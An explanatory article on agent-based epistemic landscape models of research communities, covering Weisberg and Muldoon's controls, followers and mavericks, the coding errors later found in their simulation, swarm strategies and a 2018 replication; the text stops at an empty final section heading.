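# Epistemic landscape models of explorers, followers and mavericks in research

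## What an epistemic landscape model is

An epistemic landscape model is a computer simulation of scientists searching for good ways to study a topic. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) The modeller represents the possible ways of studying the topic as places on a surface, with similar ones side by side. The height of each place represents the value of what a scientist would find out by working there. Simulated scientists move about the surface by fixed rules while the modeller records what the group discovers. Simulations in which many individuals each follow a stated rule and the modeller observes the group result are called agent-based models, and the individuals in them are called agents.

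Philosophers of science use these models to study how a research community should spread its effort when nobody knows where the good approaches lie. If every scientist joins the line of work that looks best today, a better one may go unexamined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes this as a problem of hedging bets across lines of inquiry. Most later authors have corrected, extended or criticised the model in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had already modelled scientists who choose projects for the reward, but those scientists know each project's chances of success in advance, while scientists on an epistemic landscape have to try an approach to learn how good it is.

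Weisberg and Muldoon also had in mind research in which one result opens further work. They considered this more common than problems like finding the structure of DNA, where a second discovery adds little once one team has succeeded. In their example from synthetic biology, one group of chemists made artificial counterparts of the DNA bases, a second group built them into a strand of DNA, and a third used computational methods to study the stability and electronic properties of the new molecules. Each group's work changed what the others had reason to try next, and no single result ended the research.

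Funders of AI alignment research, which tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, face the same choice. A foundation or government agency can fund work similar to what has already produced results, or a programme whose assumptions most researchers in the field reject, and it must decide without knowing which approaches are most valuable.

### Where the picture comes from

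The idea of the landscape comes from biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a species' possible gene combinations as places on a map and their fitness (roughly, how well the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce) as height. Dietrich and Skipper describe this as a kind of topographical map, with peaks where adaptive value is high and valleys where it is low. Natural selection pushes a population uphill, but a population that only climbs will get stuck on the nearest peak, even if that peak is low. In his shifting balance theory, Wright proposed that a species split into partly separate groups explores more of the map than one large population that mixes freely. The theory was very influential and, as Genes to Genomes recounts, fed a lifelong quarrel between Wright and the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher.

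An epistemic landscape adapts Wright's map by replacing gene combinations with research approaches and fitness with scientific value. Neighbouring approaches differ by a small change in how a scientist works, just as neighbouring gene combinations differ by a mutation or a recombination. Scientists, like populations, can get trapped on the nearest peak. But while drift and selection move a population, scientists choose their next step and can read about what their colleagues have found.

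### Topic, approach and significance

Each landscape covers one research topic. For Weisberg and Muldoon, a topic is about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference or an advanced monograph. Examples include young children's understanding of pretend play and opioid receptors in chemical biology.

An approach is much narrower. It consists of a research question, the instruments and techniques for gathering data, the methods for analysing it, and the background theories for interpreting it. Changing any of the four makes a different approach. Two psychologists studying pretend play take different approaches if one watches children playing alone and the other watches them in groups, or if they run the same experiment but interpret the results using different theories.

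The height of a point is its significance. Weisberg and Muldoon follow Kitcher, who held that scientists want truths that matter, since truths in general are easy to come by. Every null result in a laboratory notebook is true, for example, but most interest nobody. They take no position on what makes a truth matter, and assume only that everyone working on the topic would judge significance in the same way, or nearly so. This assumption is stronger than it may look, because it excludes disputes about which results are worth having, and many disputes between a field's mainstream and its dissenters are of that kind.

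Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, says a realistic landscape would have hundreds of dimensions. For their simulations, he and Muldoon used two dimensions for the approach and one for its significance, which he suggests treating as a slice through the larger space. They divided the surface into a grid of 101 by 101 square patches, each representing one approach, for a total of 10,201. Most patches have zero significance, and the rest form two smooth hills.

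The grid's opposite edges join, so a scientist who walks off the right side comes back on the left, and one who walks off the top comes back at the bottom. This makes the grid a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. No patch is on a border, so each has exactly eight neighbours, four that share a side with it and four that touch it at a corner. Programmers call these eight patches the Moore neighbourhood.

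It is meaningful to say that two approaches on such a grid are neighbours, but it may not be meaningful to say that one is twice as far away as another. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) illustrates the problem with two genomes that differ at only one base. It hardly makes sense to ask whether the second genome would be nearer to the first or farther away if that base were guanine instead of thymine, and the same goes for many pairs of research methods. The paper also warns that nobody knows what shape the landscapes of real sciences have.

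### What the scientists can see

At the start of a simulation, the agents know nothing about the terrain. They learn the significance of an approach by visiting it or from other agents' visits. Weisberg describes a psychologist early in her career who wants to study pretend play. She knows that another laboratory has charted the basic milestones, so she repeats that study or does a very similar one. Then she changes a detail or two and sees whether the new findings are more interesting. She has access to her own past results and some of her colleagues' results, but she does not know the significance of approaches nobody has tried.

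Other people's work reaches an agent through markers. Each agent leaves one on every patch it visits, much as a scientist leaves a publication, and an agent whose rule makes use of such information can check the eight patches around it for markers and learn how significant the marked ones are. Alexander and colleagues sort what an agent might use into three kinds:

- epistemic information, such as the significance of its current approach
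- social information, such as whether anyone has tried a given approach
- metric information, such as how far away the nearest colleague is

The rules differ mainly in which of these the agents use and how. An agent may ignore its colleagues, prefer places where they have done well, or prefer places they have not visited.

Time passes in cycles, and every agent applies its rule once per cycle. A visit to a patch represents a piece of research, which Weisberg and Muldoon idealise heavily. They assume that it costs nothing, takes equally long everywhere, and always shows the scientist the true significance of the approach. They also assume that repeated visits don't reduce a patch's value, though they grant that in real science there is little left to learn from an approach that has been studied heavily.

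### A worked example

A single row of twelve approaches is enough to show how such a search works. For simplicity, the two ends of the row are not joined.

| Approach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a scientist can test the approaches on either side of her own without these tests counting as visits, and she moves whenever one of them is more significant than her current approach. Computer scientists call this rule hill climbing. She starts at approach 2, which has a significance of 0. Approach 3 has a significance of 1, so she moves there, and then to approach 4, which has a significance of 3. Both neighbouring approaches now have a significance of 1, so she stops.

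Approach 4 is a local peak because nothing next to it is higher. The global peak, the highest point in the row, is approach 10. To reach it she would have to work through five approaches (with significance 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2) that are all worse than the one she has, with no sign on the way of anything better ahead. Staying put is the sensible decision on the evidence she can get.

A colleague who copies her, going from 2 to 3 to 4, discovers nothing new. Another colleague starts at approach 7. The neighbouring approaches, 6 and 8, are both worth 0, so the rule gives no direction, and this scientist happens to move right. The scientist then climbs through approach 9, worth 2, to approach 10, worth 6, and stops. If the first step had been to the left, the same rule would have led to approach 5 and then up to the lower peak.

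A lone climber's starting point almost entirely determines where she ends up. The rule leads to the lower peak from approaches 2 to 6 and to the higher one from approaches 8 to 12, while approaches 1 and 7 have only zeros beside them. Greater diligence would not have helped the first scientist, but the community can still do better than she did if someone starts on the far side of the flat ground or wanders there.

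### Success and progress

Modellers score a community in two ways, for which Alexander and colleagues supply the names. Epistemic success is a matter of whether the community finds all the highest peaks, and how fast; on the two-hilled grid that means the summits of both hills. Epistemic progress is the share of worthwhile approaches that somebody has visited by a given time:

progress = (approaches visited with significance above 0) ÷ (all approaches with significance above 0)

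Weisberg and Muldoon wanted the second measure because much important research takes place on the slopes, where results are valuable but not the best available.

Six of the row's twelve approaches (3, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 11) have significance above zero. The first scientist visits two of them, so progress is 2/6. The copying colleague leaves it at 2/6. The scientist who started at approach 7 adds approaches 9 and 10, which raises it to 4/6. Reaching approach 10 also achieves epistemic success, because it is the row's single highest peak. If everyone moves at the same pace, success comes on the third move.

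Success and progress need not rise together. This community has full success but has not visited a third of the worthwhile approaches. Another might reach 5/6 progress by visiting every worthwhile approach except the tenth, which is the best, because progress counts an approach worth 1 the same as an approach worth 6.

The figures also depend on what counts as a visit. In Weisberg and Muldoon's own model, a climbing scientist has to step onto a neighbouring patch to learn that it is lower, and then step back. If these steps count as visits, the first scientist also visits approach 5 and the later one also visits approach 11, so the same two walks, both heading right, give 3/6 and then 6/6. Progress figures from two models are therefore comparable only if both models count visits the same way.

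### Coordination and cognitive diversity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two senses of "division of cognitive labour", the phrase in the title of the 2009 paper. The first is coordination, in which scientists work on different approaches for whatever reason, and the second is cognitive diversity, in which they use different rules to choose their approaches.

Coordination and cognitive diversity can each occur without the other, and the row of twelve contains an example of each case. The scientists who ended on approaches 4 and 10 were coordinated, since they ended on different approaches, but they weren't cognitively diverse, because they followed the same rule from different starting points. The first scientist and her copyist used different methods but finished on the same approach. She climbed by her own tests, while the copyist went where a colleague had gone.

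Evidence for the value of coordination does not by itself show that cognitive diversity is valuable. In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, scientists spread out over several projects although they all choose in essentially the same way. To show that a community needs both bold and imitative scientists, a modeller has to compare that mixture with communities in which everyone follows the same rule, including rules that already spread scientists out. A funder who wants only coordination can commission conventional researchers to work on neglected approaches, while one who wants cognitive diversity has to find researchers who choose their problems in unusual ways.

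## The first model: controls, followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon first simulated communities in which every scientist followed the same rule, and then communities that mixed two of the rules. Their model has three kinds of scientist. Controls climb the landscape using only their own findings. Followers prefer neighbouring approaches that others have already tried successfully, and mavericks prefer neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried. In their abstract, they call mixtures of mavericks and followers "ideal in many research domains". Their simulations support only part of that claim, and the rest depends on an assumption about cost that they did not build into the model.

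Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) write in *Argumentative Landscapes* that the model became one of the best known in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups gain knowledge.

### Two hills on flat ground

Every simulation used the same grid and the same two hills. Each hill is a Gaussian, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The significance of the patch at coordinates (x, y) is

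f(x, y) = A exp(−[a(x − x₀)² + b(x − x₀)(y − y₀) + c(y − y₀)²])

where (x₀, y₀) is the position of the summit, A is its height, and a, b and c determine how quickly the ground falls away from it. One hill has its summit at (25, 25) and a height of 0.75. The other has its summit at (−5, −5), is slightly lower at 0.70, and spreads over more ground. The absolute heights mean little, because the agents respond only to whether one patch is higher than another. At the foot of each hill the significance jumps up from zero instead of tapering off, which makes the edge easy to see on a plot. Going by the patch counts that Alexander and colleagues give in their reanalysis, the two hills cover about a fifth of the grid.

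Weisberg and Muldoon chose this shape because they thought that most research topics have more than one approach that yields significant truths, and that these approaches usually form more than one cluster. They did not have a particular science in mind. They kept the hills smooth for simplicity and recommended that later work try more rugged landscapes.

The smooth landscape makes climbing very easy. Each hill has a single summit and no lesser peaks, so a scientist who keeps climbing will reach one of the two best approaches on the grid. Crossing the flat ground to find a hill is harder. The community must also avoid sending everyone up the same hill.

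### How each scientist moves

All the agents start at random places on the flat ground, each facing a random direction.

A control remembers only the significance of her current patch and the previous one. In each cycle she steps forward one patch and compares the two. If the new patch is higher, she takes another step in the same direction. If it is lower, she goes back and picks a new direction at random. If it is equal, as it is everywhere on the flat ground, she has a 2% chance of taking a step in a random direction and otherwise stays where she is until the next cycle. The occasional random step eventually gets her off flat ground, but it isn't enough to move her off a summit. She doesn't notice other scientists, even one on the same patch.

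A follower begins each cycle by looking for markers on the eight patches around her. If any marked patch is more significant than her own, she moves to the most significant one, choosing at random if there is a tie. If there are marked patches but none is more significant than her own, she moves to an unmarked patch, or stops if all eight are marked. If she sees no markers, she moves to a neighbouring patch at random.

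If a maverick's last move took her to a less significant patch, she goes back to the previous one and picks a new random direction. Otherwise, she looks for neighbouring patches without markers and moves to one of them at random. If all eight neighbours have markers, she moves to one that is more significant than her present patch, or stops if there is none.

Suppose a scientist has just moved from a patch worth 2 to a patch worth 3. Two of the eight neighbouring patches are marked as visited, the one she came from and one worth 4 that a colleague found earlier. A follower moves to the patch worth 4. A maverick ignores it and moves to one of the six unvisited patches. If that patch is worth 2.5, she returns to the patch worth 3 on the next cycle. A control keeps moving in the direction she was facing, and finds the patch worth 4 only if it lies straight ahead.

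Mavericks in this model are milder than the name suggests. They avoid repeating other people's work, but they judge their results by the same standard as everyone else and retreat whenever a new approach proves worse than the last. They never persist with a disappointing approach in the belief that their colleagues have misjudged it.

### Communities of one kind

Weisberg and Muldoon ran the search 100 times with ten controls. Each run ended when at least one control had reached each summit, or after 50,000 cycles. The controls found both peaks in 95 runs. These successful searches took 6,075 cycles on average, but the median was only 2,553 because a few very long searches raised the mean. The fastest took 553 cycles and the slowest 43,004. Weisberg and Muldoon suggest imagining a cycle as one day of research, which would make the median search seven years long and the 50,000-cycle limit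 almost 137 years. They interpret the five failures as runs in which all ten controls had settled on the same summit.

Larger communities of controls were more reliable. Twenty controls found both peaks in every run and took half the median time. Beyond about thirty controls, adding ten more made little difference to the speed. Progress rose in proportion to the number of controls, but slowly. A community of 400 had reached a progress score of 0.24 after 500 cycles and 0.69 after 10,000. Weisberg and Muldoon thought controls were slow partly because they could not learn from one another.

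Followers can learn from one another, but they did much worse than the controls. In 100 runs, ten followers never found both peaks and found one in only 3% of runs. With 200 followers, the community found both in 12% of runs. The authors stopped these runs after 1,000 cycles because trial runs had shown that followers settle early. The successful communities took only 56 cycles on average, which suggested to the authors that some members had started right beside a hill. Progress after 1,000 cycles was 0.0065 for ten followers and 0.17 for 400. Fewer than 300 controls could reach 0.17 in half the time.

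The paths of individual followers showed what had gone wrong. Those who started near a hill climbed it behind one another, although some met on the slope and circled there without reaching the top. The great majority started far from either hill and never got near one. They kept circling on their own tracks or their neighbours', behaviour that Alexander and colleagues later traced largely to a coding error.

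Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs and needed 80 cycles on average. If a cycle is a day, that is less than three months, whereas successful searches by ten controls averaged more than sixteen years. Twenty mavericks always succeeded. Adding more saved little time, with 100 mavericks taking 37 cycles on average and 200 taking 33.

| | Controls | Followers | Mavericks |
|---|---|---|---|
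| Runs in which ten agents found both peaks | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| Average cycles for ten agents to find both | 6,075 | never found both | 80 |
| Progress of 400 agents | 0.24 after 500 cycles, 0.69 after 10,000 | 0.17 after 1,000 cycles | 0.90 after 200 cycles |

A small group of mavericks still left most of the worthwhile approaches unexplored. Ten of them reached a progress of only 0.10 after 200 cycles and 0.12 after 500, because they climbed so efficiently that they reached the peaks before seeing much of the slopes. With 100 mavericks, progress after 200 cycles was 0.55, and with 400 it was 0.90. A community needs a handful of mavericks to find the best approaches quickly, but hundreds to examine all the worthwhile ones.

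Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that information about other people's work can help or harm a community, depending on how its members use it. Mavericks and followers read the same markers and respond in opposite ways. Within the model, the comparison is strong evidence that avoiding repetition helps. It is not evidence for cognitive diversity, because everyone in an all-maverick community follows the same rule.

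### Adding mavericks to followers

Simulations of mixed communities tested the effect of diversity. The first added one maverick to 400 followers and ran for 1,000 cycles. Average progress rose by 0.02, and the community visited 232 more approaches, including worthless ones. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Adding one more follower instead made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.144).

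Adding one maverick therefore helps this community more than adding one follower. But the result does not show that the maverick changed what the followers did. She can enter a new patch in every cycle, so in 1,000 cycles she had ample time to visit all 232 extra approaches herself.

Next they added mavericks ten at a time, up to fifty, to communities of 10 to 400 followers, and measured progress after 500 cycles. Adding ten mavericks raised progress from 0.07 to 0.15 in a community of 100 followers, and from 0.17 to 0.28 in a community of 400.

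Weisberg and Muldoon describe these changes as increases of 214% and 165%, but those percentages are the new values divided by the old ones (0.15 ÷ 0.07 is about 2.14, and 0.28 ÷ 0.17 is about 1.65). Progress actually increased by about 114% in the first community and 65% in the second.

Weisberg and Muldoon argued that the mavericks could not have produced the whole gain by themselves. If they had, the same ten mavericks should have added about the same amount to a community of any size, or slightly less to a large one, where followers would already have visited some of the patches. Instead, the gain was 0.08 with 100 followers and 0.11 with 400. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks had freed many followers who were stuck and led them to better patches.

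The follower's rule makes this possible. Suppose a follower stands on flat ground at the foot of a hill whose slope nobody has visited. She cannot see that the next patch is valuable, so she may wander off in another direction. Once a maverick has crossed that patch and left a marker, the follower sees a marked approach better than her own and moves to it. From there she can follow the maverick's trail up the hill. Weisberg later described this as unlocking approaches that followers would otherwise have avoided.

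The results are weaker evidence of stimulation than the paper suggests. Ten mavericks working alone reached 0.12 in the same 500 cycles, which is more than either gain. If each group had performed as it did alone, and the groups had visited entirely different patches, the mixed communities would have reached 0.19 and 0.29. They reached 0.15 and 0.28. These lower totals do not rule out stimulation, because some overlap between the groups is to be expected.

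The remaining difference, between 0.08 and 0.11, might come from changes in the mavericks' routes rather than from more active followers. Mavericks avoid marked patches, so their routes change when more followers are leaving markers. Telling the two explanations apart requires counting each group's discoveries separately, as Alexander and colleagues later did.

In a third set of simulations, the authors kept the community at 400 scientists and varied the proportion of mavericks from none to all. This time they measured total progress, the number of approaches visited in 500 cycles, whether or not those approaches had any significance. Replacing between 2% and 10% of the followers with mavericks first tripled and then quadrupled total progress. With 40% mavericks, the community visited around 90% of the approaches on the grid.

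Weisberg and Muldoon again credited mavericks with stimulating followers. They argued that mavericks soon reach the summits and stop, leaving followers to do most of the later exploring. But the short search times in the all-maverick runs measure only how long the first scientist took to reach each summit. Other mavericks might still have been crossing the flat ground long afterwards and adding to total progress. Total progress is also a strange thing to maximise, since the model makes about four fifths of the approaches it counts worthless.

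### From the results to the advice

Communities made up only of mavericks did better than any mixture of mavericks and followers. One hundred mavericks reached a progress of 0.55 after 200 cycles, while 10 mavericks and 400 followers, a community four times as large, reached 0.28 after 500 cycles. Total progress was also highest when all 400 scientists were mavericks. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, therefore takes the model to suggest that it would be best if every scientist were of the exploring type. Weisberg conceded in 2010 that pure maverick communities outperform mixtures of the same size.

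Weisberg and Muldoon nonetheless recommended many followers and a few mavericks. They based this on an added assumption that a maverick costs more than a follower. Followers can borrow techniques, equipment and background research from their neighbours. A maverick must do much more herself, and without a large budget this would burden her professionally, institutionally and personally. If money is limited, a community might therefore get more from many followers and a few mavericks than from mavericks alone.

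The assumption is plausible, but the simulation treats research as free. The best mixture also depends on how much more a maverick costs than a follower. One hundred mavericks would cost more than ten mavericks and 400 followers only if each maverick cost over 4.4 times as much as a follower (400 ÷ 90). Even then, the mixed community would have made about half as much progress, in more than twice as many cycles. Thoma argued more generally that followers discover so little in this model that including them might not be worthwhile even if they were much cheaper.

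Weisberg and Muldoon also thought followers well suited to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the puzzle-solving within a shared framework that he said makes up most research. Followers would fill in the details and search thoroughly for significant approaches that others had missed, while mavericks would be poor at long, patient tasks such as adding a decimal place to a known constant. This may be true of real scientists, but in the simulation 400 followers on their own visited only slightly more than 1,000 of the 10,201 approaches in 500 cycles, or about three new approaches each by Thoma's reckoning. Patient work on a single approach also adds nothing to measured progress, because only the first visit to a patch counts.

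Weisberg and Muldoon said it would be premature to draw quantitative conclusions from the model before testing what happens when its idealisations are relaxed, and they declined to say what proportion of mavericks would be best. They also noted that the model leaves out the further investment real scientists need to turn a promising approach into publishable results.

Some of the model's simplifications favour mavericks. Because every visit reveals the true significance of an approach, nobody needs to check a colleague's result, and a follower who repeats an approach contributes nothing. Thoma objects that real scientists would have no reason to duplicate work under those conditions. The model also leaves out the resources that research uses, which helps mavericks because they try many worthless approaches on their way to a hill.

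Weisberg tested the cost assumption himself in 2010. He gave a community of 250 scientists a fixed pool of resources, from which a follower used one unit per cycle and a maverick ten. He and his students expected a mixture to make the most progress under modest limits. In most scenarios, however, pure communities of mavericks still made the most progress, although their resources ran out much sooner. A mixture did best only when he cut the resources so severely that an all-maverick community could run for about 25 cycles, and even then the best mixture contained far more mavericks than he had expected. He called the results preliminary and concluded that mavericks' greater use of resources could not fully explain why real research communities are mixed.

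## The reanalysis that found errors in the code

Alexander and colleagues first asked how quickly scientists with almost no strategy would find the two summits. They reasoned that no rational scientist should do worse than that. The controls in the 2009 model did far worse, and in looking for the reason, they found two programming errors, one in the rule for controls and one in the rule for followers.

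### Slower than wandering at random

They tried two very simple kinds of agent. One picks a direction at the start and walks in a straight line, whatever the significance of the approaches she crosses. Because the grid's edges join, she never has to turn round. If the slope of her path is a ratio of two whole numbers, the path eventually closes into a loop and she repeats it. Almost all slopes are irrational, however, and then the path never closes and in time passes through every patch. The paper calls these agents foliators, after the mathematical name for this way of wrapping lines round a torus.

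The other kind wanders. On flat ground she steps to one of the eight neighbouring patches at random, and once she touches a hill she climbs it and stays at the top. For a single wanderer, the expected time to reach a hill has an exact solution. Let k(n, m) be the expected number of steps from the patch at (n, m). On a hill, k is 0. On flat ground,

k(n, m) = 1 + (1/8) × (sum of k over the eight neighbouring patches)

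because she uses up one step and is then equally likely to be on any of the eight. Each patch of flat ground supplies one such equation. Solving them together gives an average of 882 steps, and slightly over 1,600 from the worst starting places.

A community of ten needs less time because only the first arrival at each peak counts. The authors simulated 5,000 communities of ten random walkers and 5,000 of ten straight-line walkers. The random walkers found both peaks in 98.9% of runs and took 249 steps on average. The straight-line walkers found both in 99.8% of runs and took 1,855 steps on average. The ten controls in the 2009 paper found both in 95% of runs and took 6,075 cycles on average.

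The straight-line walkers were slower than the random walkers because they never climb. They have to cross the exact patch at each summit by luck, while a random walker only has to touch the edge of a hill. Controls do climb, so they should have easily beaten the straight-line walkers, yet they took three times as long as the straight-line walkers and 24 times as long as the random walkers. Alexander and colleagues grant that their random walkers had one advantage, since they could tell which way was up, while a control has to step onto a patch to find out. But they did not think this could explain so large a gap.

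### Why the controls stood still

Weisberg and Muldoon had made their program available, so Alexander and colleagues could compare it with the published rules. Under those rules, a control steps forward at the start of every cycle and rarely changes direction on flat ground, so it should cross flat ground in long straight stretches.

The program left out the opening step. On flat ground, a control did nothing in 98% of cycles and took one step in a random direction in the other 2%. Alexander and colleagues call these controls "lethargic random walkers". They also found a mistake in the published wording, under which a control on rising ground would step forward twice in one cycle.

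The delay is easily large enough to explain the controls' poor results. A random walker who moves only once in fifty cycles would need about 12,450 cycles to take an average of 249 steps, roughly double what Weisberg and Muldoon measured. The comparison is crude, partly because they cut off the longest searches at 50,000 cycles.

The delay also casts doubt on their view that in the five failed runs all ten controls had settled on the same summit. A control on flat ground takes only about 1,000 steps in 50,000 cycles, and a lone random walker needs 882 steps on average just to reach a hill, so some of those communities may have run out of time. All ten agents ended on the same peak in only 56 of the 5,000 communities of random walkers.

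The 2009 paper compared scientists who moved in every cycle with scientists who hardly moved at all. Its finding that mavericks search much faster than people working alone depends on that comparison.

### The follower's loop

The error in the follower rule is a single symbol. The published rule sends a follower to a visited neighbouring patch only if that patch is *more* significant than her own (>), but the program tested whether it was *at least as* significant (≥). This makes little difference on a slope, but it traps her almost at once on flat ground, where every patch is worth 0.

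Suppose a follower starts on flat ground at patch A, with no colleagues nearby. Under the faulty program she moves as follows:

1. None of the eight patches around A has a marker, so she picks one at random and steps to patch B. A now carries her own marker.
2. From B she sees one marked neighbour, A. It is worth 0 and so is B. Since 0 is at least as great as 0, she steps back to A.
3. From A she sees one marked neighbour, B, also worth 0, so she steps to B.
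4. She is where she was at the start of the second move, and she repeats moves 2 and 3 until the simulation ends.

Under the published rule, she instead ignores A on her second move, because A is not worth more than B, and steps to one of the seven unvisited patches around B. She then continues across the flat ground.

In the program, a follower could not tell her own markers from anyone else's, so she followed herself in circles. Only followers who stepped onto a hill before they began circling could succeed, which is why followers usually failed but were very quick when they succeeded. Weisberg and Muldoon had interpreted the circling as a weakness of following as a strategy.

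### Results with the repaired rules

Alexander and colleagues then ran the simulations again with both faults corrected.

| | Mavericks | Followers | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| Average cycles for 10 agents to find both | 121 | 123 | 107 |
| Average cycles for 100 agents to find both | 54 | 52 | 42 |
| Average cycles for 200 agents to find both | 49 | 43 | 33 |
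| Progress of 100 agents after 200 cycles | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Progress of 200 agents after 200 cycles | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

With 100 or 200 agents, every community found both peaks, whatever its type. Followers, which had done very poorly in the 2009 results, were slightly faster than mavericks. Controls were the fastest at all three community sizes and also explored much more of the worthwhile part of the landscape.

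The repaired controls succeed because they cross the flat ground in nearly straight lines, like the straight-line walkers, and then climb, like the random walkers. A scientist who walks straight for 100 steps ends up 100 steps from where she began, while one who turns at random at every step usually ends up only about ten steps away. Mavericks avoid visited patches but choose at random among the unvisited ones, so they cross flat ground more slowly.

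The original paper's most striking claim, that mavericks vastly outperform the other strategies, does not hold once the code is corrected. Mavericks still make much more progress than followers in the same time, so on this landscape avoiding other people's work leads to more exploration than copying it. But controls, which ignore other people's work, outperform both.

### Counting the followers' discoveries separately

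The other main claim was that mavericks stimulate followers. Weisberg and Muldoon had inferred this from the progress of whole communities, but Alexander and colleagues counted each group's discoveries separately. They added between 10 and 50 mavericks to communities of 100, 200, 300 and 400 followers running the corrected code, ran each combination 100 times, and recorded what each group had visited after 1,000 cycles.

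The followers gained nothing from the mavericks' presence. A hundred followers visited 23% of the worthwhile approaches on their own and 21% with 50 mavericks beside them. In the larger communities, too, adding mavericks hardly changed the followers' progress. The community's total still rose when mavericks joined, but only because of the mavericks' own discoveries.

If either group affected the other, the followers held back the mavericks. Fifty mavericks visited 19% of the worthwhile approaches when they shared the grid with 100 followers, 15% with 200, 14% with 300 and 12% with 400. This is probably because mavericks avoid marked patches, and more followers mark more patches.

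The stimulation that Weisberg and Muldoon described may still have happened in their own simulations. When a maverick passes close to a follower stuck between two patches, she marks new patches that are also worth 0, and the follower may step onto one of them and escape along the trail. But in that case the mavericks were freeing followers trapped by a programming error, who, as Alexander and colleagues put it, "should not have been stuck in the first place".

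Under the repaired rule, a follower at the foot of an unexplored hill can still benefit from a maverick's trail. The separate counts show only that such cases added nothing overall. This is not surprising on a smooth landscape, where a follower who wanders onto a hill can climb it without a maverick's trail.

Alexander and colleagues point out that even if mavericks do stimulate followers, this would justify mixed communities only if each stimulated follower achieved more than a maverick would in her place.

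### Swarms

To test whether a community needs different kinds of scientist, Alexander and colleagues also designed a single strategy for everyone to follow, based on biologists' models of flocking birds and schooling fish. A "swarm" scientist pays attention to where her colleagues are and which way they are heading, rather than to where they have been. She is like a researcher who keeps up with the journals and conferences in her area and wants to work close to the current trend without duplicating anyone.

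Each agent has two circles around her, a zone of repulsion and a zone of orientation. If a colleague enters the zone of repulsion, she turns away. Otherwise, if any colleagues are in the zone of orientation, she turns to match their average direction. She then takes a step forward. When the zone of orientation is larger, the agents move together, which the authors call a flocking swarm. When the zone of repulsion is larger, the agents never align and only keep their distance, which makes a repulsing swarm.

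Swarm agents climb by guesswork rather than in the ordinary way. In each cycle on a hill, an agent may guess the direction of the nearest summit, with a probability of 3% in the flocking swarm and 1.5% in the repulsing one. If she does, she takes a step towards it, but she may lose the direction again as she adjusts to her neighbours.

With 100 agents, half of the repulsing swarms had found both peaks within 37 cycles, compared with 41 cycles for repaired controls and 54 for mavericks. The flocking swarm was no faster than the mavericks. In communities of ten, the swarms always found both peaks, but a quarter of the maverick communities never did. The maverick communities that found both did so sooner than the swarms.

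A repulsing swarm of 100 agents had visited 86% of the worthwhile approaches after 200 cycles and 99% after 500, while 100 mavericks stayed at 37%. Alexander and colleagues use such progress figures to argue that communities with only one kind of agent can do very well, but they warn in a note that the comparison is probably not meaningful. Mavericks, followers and controls stop once they reach a peak, while swarm agents keep moving and visiting new approaches. This difference does not affect the comparison of how long each group takes to find the peaks.

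Swarm agents also have information that the others lack. They occasionally get insight into where the summit is, and they can measure how far away their colleagues are, although distances between research approaches may not mean anything. The repaired controls are therefore better evidence against the need for diversity, because they have no special abilities and stop at peaks as mavericks do. A community of only controls still beats a community of mavericks on both measures.

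### The same results in another programming language

Three years later, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018) reported in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* that they had reproduced the original results and that the model's computing mechanism was correct. The 2015 paper had compared a different pair of rules, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

Weisberg and Muldoon wrote their simulation in NetLogo, a language designed for agent-based models, with many built-in functions. An error in one of those functions could distort the results without the modeller noticing. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore rewrote the model in FreePascal, a general-purpose language that gives the programmer closer control. If a quirk of NetLogo had produced the original results, the new version should have given different ones.

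They worked from the original code, which Weisberg and Muldoon had shared with them. They noticed that its follower rule differed from the published one and rebuilt the rule as coded, with "greater than or equal". Their followers got stuck in the same loop. They do not discuss the controls' delay, and they changed the control rule so that a control looks at all her neighbours before moving. But 400 of their controls made about as much progress as 400 of the original ones, and far less than the repaired controls, so the delay must have survived in some form.

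Their replication therefore shows that NetLogo carried out Weisberg and Muldoon's instructions faithfully. It could not show that Weisberg and Muldoon had meant to give those instructions, because a program that follows the same instructions repeats any mistakes in them. Alexander and colleagues had instead compared the program with the published description, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto agree with their findings about the follower rule.

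The second half of the 2018 paper tested two other versions of that rule:

- G-followers move to a visited patch only if it is more significant than their own. This is in effect the rule that Weisberg and Muldoon had published. It made followers about ten times as efficient as the original ones.
- N-followers may also move to a visited patch of equal significance, but never to one they have visited themselves. They were about fifteen times as efficient as the original followers.

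The N-follower has a realistic motive. A scientist may have good reason to join colleagues whose work is no better than hers, for instance because their approach suits her laboratory, but she has no reason to return to an approach she has already tried without success.

In mixed communities of 400, the type of follower clearly affected progress when mavericks made up no more than about 15% of the total. It had an even larger effect on total progress, which also counts worthless approaches. A community with the original followers needed many mavericks to explore most of the grid, whereas one with G-followers explored widely however many mavericks it had. Changing one symbol in the program could therefore completely change advice about the right share of mavericks.

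Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto draw a second, less secure lesson, that scientists do better by learning from others than by working alone. The original results had suggested the opposite, because controls did better than followers. In the reanalysis, G-followers and N-followers outperformed the controls, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had repaired only the followers. When Alexander and colleagues repaired the rules for both controls and followers, 100 controls reached a progress of 0.67 in 200 cycles and 100 followers reached 0.23, which again favored working alone.

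The 2018 paper also suggests that mavericks still open up paths for the improved followers. However, it measures the progress of whole communities, so the separate counts from 2015 are better evidence on this point.

### An unexplained gap in the maverick figures

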